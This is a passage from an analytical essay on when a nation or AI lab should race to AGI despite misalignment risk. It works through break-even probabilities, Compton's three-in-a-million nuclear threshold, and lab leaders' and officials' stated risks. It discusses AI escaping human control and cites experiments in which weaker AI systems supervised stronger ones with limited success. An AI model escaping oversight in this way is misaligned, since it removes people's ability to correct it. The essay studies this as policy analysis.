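People who agree on every forecast can still assign different values to v, because they care about different things. Suppose two Americans both think a winner's lead has a 40% chance of lasting, whichever country wins. If America's lead lasts, they think there is a 25% chance that its leaders will take power permanently. Both set q_cede at 15% and assign a value of 1 to a world dominated by nobody or by a democratic America.

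One of them judges outcomes by how people now alive would live. She values a permanent dictatorship, Chinese or American, at 0.7 and a future without one at 1. She puts the chance of such a dictatorship at 40% after a Chinese victory and 10% after an American one, so the two victories are worth 0.88 and 0.97 on average. Dividing the first by the second gives a v of 0.91, and her break-even probability is 23%.

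The other gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and thinks a permanent dictatorship of either kind would destroy nine-tenths of the future's value. For him a Chinese victory is worth 0.64 and an American victory 0.91, so his v is 0.70 and his break-even probability is 40%. He tolerates more risk than she does, even though people who care most about the distant future often fear extinction most. This is because he thinks permanent dictatorship would destroy most of that future too.

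An official who cares only about whether his own government survives would tolerate more still. If lasting foreign dominance is worth nothing to him, and a seizure of power by his own leaders does not trouble him, his break-even probability is 49%. The differences grow if a lead is more likely to last:

| Who is judging | 40% chance that a lead lasts | 80% chance that a lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
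| Citizen thinking of people now alive | 23% (v = 0.91) | 31% (v = 0.81) |
| Someone who weighs all future people | 40% (v = 0.70) | 71% (v = 0.34) |
| Official who counts only his government's survival | 49% (v = 0.60) | 83% (v = 0.20) |

People who live in neither country may think it matters little which one wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the claim that it is morally right, which requires that nation's victory to be much better for the whole world than its rival's. An American official may have good selfish reasons to race at a 40% risk of misalignment, but an Indonesian who remembers the mass killings America supported in 1965 would share that risk and might expect little benefit from an American victory.

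A Chinese official who cares only about the Party's survival would make the same calculation about an American victory. If he thinks an unopposed America would run a 15% misalignment risk, his break-even probability is also 49%. America could lower this figure by convincing him that it would leave the Party in charge of China after winning. If he valued that outcome at 0.6 instead of 0, his v would rise from 0.60 to 0.84, and he would stop racing at a 29% risk.

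## Thresholds that decision-makers and the public have stated

People who run dangerous weapons programs almost never say what risk of destroying everyone would make them stop. The one well-known exception is Arthur Compton, a Nobel-winning physicist who ran the Chicago arm of the Manhattan Project. In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl S. Buck wrote, after a conversation with him, that he would have abandoned the project if the chance of the atomic bomb vaporizing the earth was more than about three in a million. She wrote that the calculated chance was slightly lower, so the work went on.

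In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse in a chain reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, traveled to Michigan to warn Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints Pearl Buck's account of Compton's response: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

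### How far to trust the story

The remark about the Nazis is better documented than the number, because Compton's 1956 memoir includes the remark but no numerical threshold. The memoir says only that the bombs must never be made without a reliable conclusion that they could not ignite the air or the sea. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

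Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that Compton apparently never corrected Pearl Buck's report of his three-in-a-million threshold. Kent infers that Compton probably did give the figure, since an accusation of gambling with humanity's future would have been easy to deny. But he can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.

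Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations that settled the question. Bethe had quickly found a runaway reaction incredibly unlikely. In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller analysis, which compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were larger at every temperature, even on generous assumptions about how easily nitrogen fuses. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, says the margin narrows to a factor of about 1.6, but only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb could make the air.

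The 1946 report gave no probability of catastrophe. It left open a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. Another group redid the analysis in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that a chain reaction would require oceans with twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb far bigger than anyone could build. Bethe concluded that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

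### What three in a million would imply

If stopping the project meant a Nazi victory, and a German bomb carried no risk of igniting the air, then q_cede is zero and the break-even probability is 1 − v. Compton's improvised threshold of three in a million gives a v of 0.999997. This would mean that he valued life under the Nazis at 99.9997% of an Allied victory, with extinction valued at zero.

He might have meant something close to that if he was thinking of all future generations. Suppose Nazi rule had made one century worthless before people recovered their freedom. If every year counts equally, that century holds three-millionths of the value of a future lasting about 33 million years. This reasoning fails if the dictatorship never ends, which is why Aschenbrenner can fear extinction and still favor racing.

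The Allies might also have won without an atomic bomb. If stopping work on it raised the chance of a Nazi victory by only ten percentage points, the same threshold would imply that Nazi rule was worth 99.997% as much as an Allied victory. If the increase were a tenth of a percentage point, the figure would be 99.7%. Both values are very high for someone who called Nazi rule slavery.

The assumption about the German bomb is the weakest. If an American bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, a German one could too. If Germany had been certain to explode a bomb, the danger would have been the same whether or not the United States stopped, as in Tan's model, and no v below 1 would give Compton's threshold. If the chance of a German bomb was 50%, stopping would have removed only half the danger, so v would have to be 0.9999985.

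Germany was not close to a bomb. It had mostly given up by 1942 because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet that might turn into a glowing star, but Nautilus says this was not why the project lapsed. Germany surrendered two months before the first American test in July 1945, so by then no one had to risk igniting the atmosphere to escape Nazi slavery.

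Compton's limit of three in a million looks strict or lax depending on the comparison. Kent multiplies the chance of catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton's limit comes to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. Someone who counted only those people and thought the bomb would shorten the war by a day could have accepted a higher risk than Compton did. But Kent calculates that, to be consistent with ordinary rules on radiation, the risk could be no more than about one in a quadrillion a year, even if future generations are ignored.

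Kent wrote his paper about a fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory could create a form of matter that would consume the earth. One team of physicists had argued that the collider was safe, and at first said that an upper limit on the risk of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error." They dropped the remark after Kent criticized it. He concluded that society should agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and that experts with no stake in the experiment should take part in the debate.

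### A Compton constant for AI

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors proposed the term "Compton constant" for the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control of the earth. They put it above 90%. This is an estimate of the risk, not a limit on how much risk is acceptable. It is close to q_race in the common notation, averaged over the possible winners.

Like the overall forecasts, a Compton constant of 90% leaves out the risk after ceding, so it is not enough to decide whether to race. If that risk were 50%, racing would be better only when v is below 0.2.

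The estimate is also much less well supported than the 1946 analysis. Tegmark and his co-authors used four games to test how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. With a large gap in ability, supervision succeeded about half the time in the most favorable game. This result is a reason to worry about relying on such supervision, but getting from it to a 90% chance of losing the earth takes a good deal of judgment. Physicists could assess nuclear ignition by comparing energy gained with energy lost, but nobody knows of an equivalent comparison for AI.

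### Lab leaders who state a risk and continue

Some heads of AI companies have stated risks tens of thousands of times higher than Compton's limit. In September 2025 Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly." In March 2024 Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at perhaps 10% or 20%, and said the likely good outweighed the bad. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies have continued to develop AI.

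A person can want a pause and still race, as Musk did. He signed the March 2023 open letter that, as Roussel and colleagues recount, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The same year, he launched his own AI company, xAI. He said then that he would pause if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. Amodei likewise argues that if his side does not build the technology, authoritarian powers may.

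The table below treats a 25% risk as the chance of loss of control if the speaker's side races and wins. Amodei's figure is broader because it includes other ways things could go very badly. Each row is a set of beliefs that someone who states this risk might hold.

| Possible beliefs | Rival's risk | v | Worth of racing | Worth of ceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is the same whoever builds | 25% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
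| The rival is more careless, but its values are just as good | 35% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| An unhurried rival would be careful, but its rule would be terrible | 5% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| An unhurried rival would be careful, and its rule would be tolerable | 5% | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

Any of the first three sets of beliefs would lead a person to keep building, and only the last would lead them to stop. An observer could not tell whether the leader who keeps building fears the rival's values, fears its carelessness, or thinks the danger is unavoidable.

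The stated risk narrows the possibilities a little. A leader with v at 0.95 can consistently accept a 25% risk only if ceding would leave a risk of at least 21%, so racing can add no more than four percentage points. With v at 0.8, ceding would have to leave a risk of only about 6%, and racing can add up to 19 points. With v below 0.75, racing is the better choice even if the rival would run no risk. For Musk's range of 10% to 20%, a leader with v at 0.95 would have to believe that ceding leaves a risk of at least 5% if racing carries a 10% risk, or at least 16% if it carries a 20% risk.

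A company's rival may be another American company rather than China. Most of the public would then set v close to 1, and the main respectable reason to continue is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium, that one's own laboratory is safer. A chief executive may also want profit or a place in history, which would make his own v lower than the public's. His decision to continue would then be weak evidence of what is best for everyone else.

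### Officials who point to China

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. Compton had treated slavery as the lesser evil, but Vance saw the prospect of it as a reason to doubt that America could stop.

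Vance raised something like slavery as a possible result of a Chinese lead. If he thought it was certain, he might set v at 0.1. With a 15% risk that an unopposed China would lose control, his break-even probability would then be about 92%. If he thought slavery had a 30% chance of happening, and that a Chinese lead would otherwise be no worse than an American one, v would be 0.73 and the break-even probability 38%. His answer is consistent with either estimate, and also with the view that giving up America's lead would not reduce the risk because China would be just as likely to lose control.

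President Trump's remarks suggest that he sees little danger in winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes his statement that America leads China "and will continue to do so," and cites a September 2026 New York Times headline saying he thinks a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. A president who put the risk of misalignment at 1% would race at any v below 0.99, even if China would run no risk. Such a president could hold a fairly mild view of Chinese rule and still dismiss every call for a pause. The same paper argues that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to treat it as science fiction, which would also lead them to dismiss such calls.

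Government conduct isn't clear evidence of a very low v either. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. Suppose each side would run a 15% misalignment risk if it won, and chip sales lowered America's chance of winning by one percentage point. That loss would be twenty times as bad if v is 0 as it would be if v is 0.95. A government that saw Chinese victory as no better than extinction should be very reluctant to sell. It might still sell if it thought this would slow China's own chip industry, so the sales don't prove that v is high.

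In 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but did not name a level of risk at which the program should stop. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to a moratorium because it would "hand an enormous advantage to China," according to Roussel and colleagues. As evidence, it cited an announcement by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, of a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The announcement is relevant to who would win, but not to how bad a Chinese win would be or how likely either side is to lose control.

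Chinese officials have also spoken about controlling AI. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that a driver cannot confidently press the accelerator without working brakes. He did not say whether China would slow down if America did not. A country that is behind also gains from a slower race, whatever it believes about the danger.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports no sign in China of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. If China does start racing from behind, that will be weak evidence about its leaders' values, because they could make that choice even if they expected to live tolerably well under American dominance. For example, suppose Chinese officials think they have a 30% chance of winning, that a race would carry a 20% misalignment risk whichever side won, and that an unopposed America would run a 15%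 risk. They should then race if their v for an American victory is below 0.83.

### What polls and games have asked

Polls show broad support for caution, but pollsters rarely mention what happens if another country is less cautious. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 pause letter, in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and about 60% supported the six-month pause.

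People can give these answers and still want America to race. Agreeing that superintelligence should wait until it is safe most naturally means that everyone should wait. It doesn't settle what to do if a rival refuses to wait.

Two surveys came closer to measuring the trade-off between safety and winning the race. In one, conducted in 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if this slowed AI down, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose faster development. But slower development doesn't necessarily mean losing the race, and many respondents may have assumed that America would stay ahead.

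The other, a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, did mention coming first. Respondents chose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the poll described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a respondent who was afraid of China could have chosen it for that reason. The poll shows that most respondents didn't favor racing to be first when the alternative sounded protective, but it doesn't measure how much risk of losing control people would accept to avoid a Chinese victory.

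Games and experiments have not established a threshold either. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han included no shared disaster for players to weigh against a rival's win. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise in which participants act for governments and AI companies, is closer to the real situation. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games and emphasized how destabilizing races were and how much depended on cooperation. But the players were not asked for a break-even probability, and they knew that nobody would die if they lost control. The rules also fix how dangerous the technology is, so the number of games that end badly partly reflects the designers' own forecast.

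A pollster could measure v more directly, for example by asking people to choose between a Chinese AGI that is certain to stay under control and an American one with a stated chance of escaping control, and varying that chance between respondents. This is the gamble that defines v, so the chance at which a person switches to the Chinese AGI is 1 − v. If half the respondents had switched by the time the chance reached 10%, the median v would be 0.9. The question would also have to say whether China's lead would last, because v depends heavily on that.
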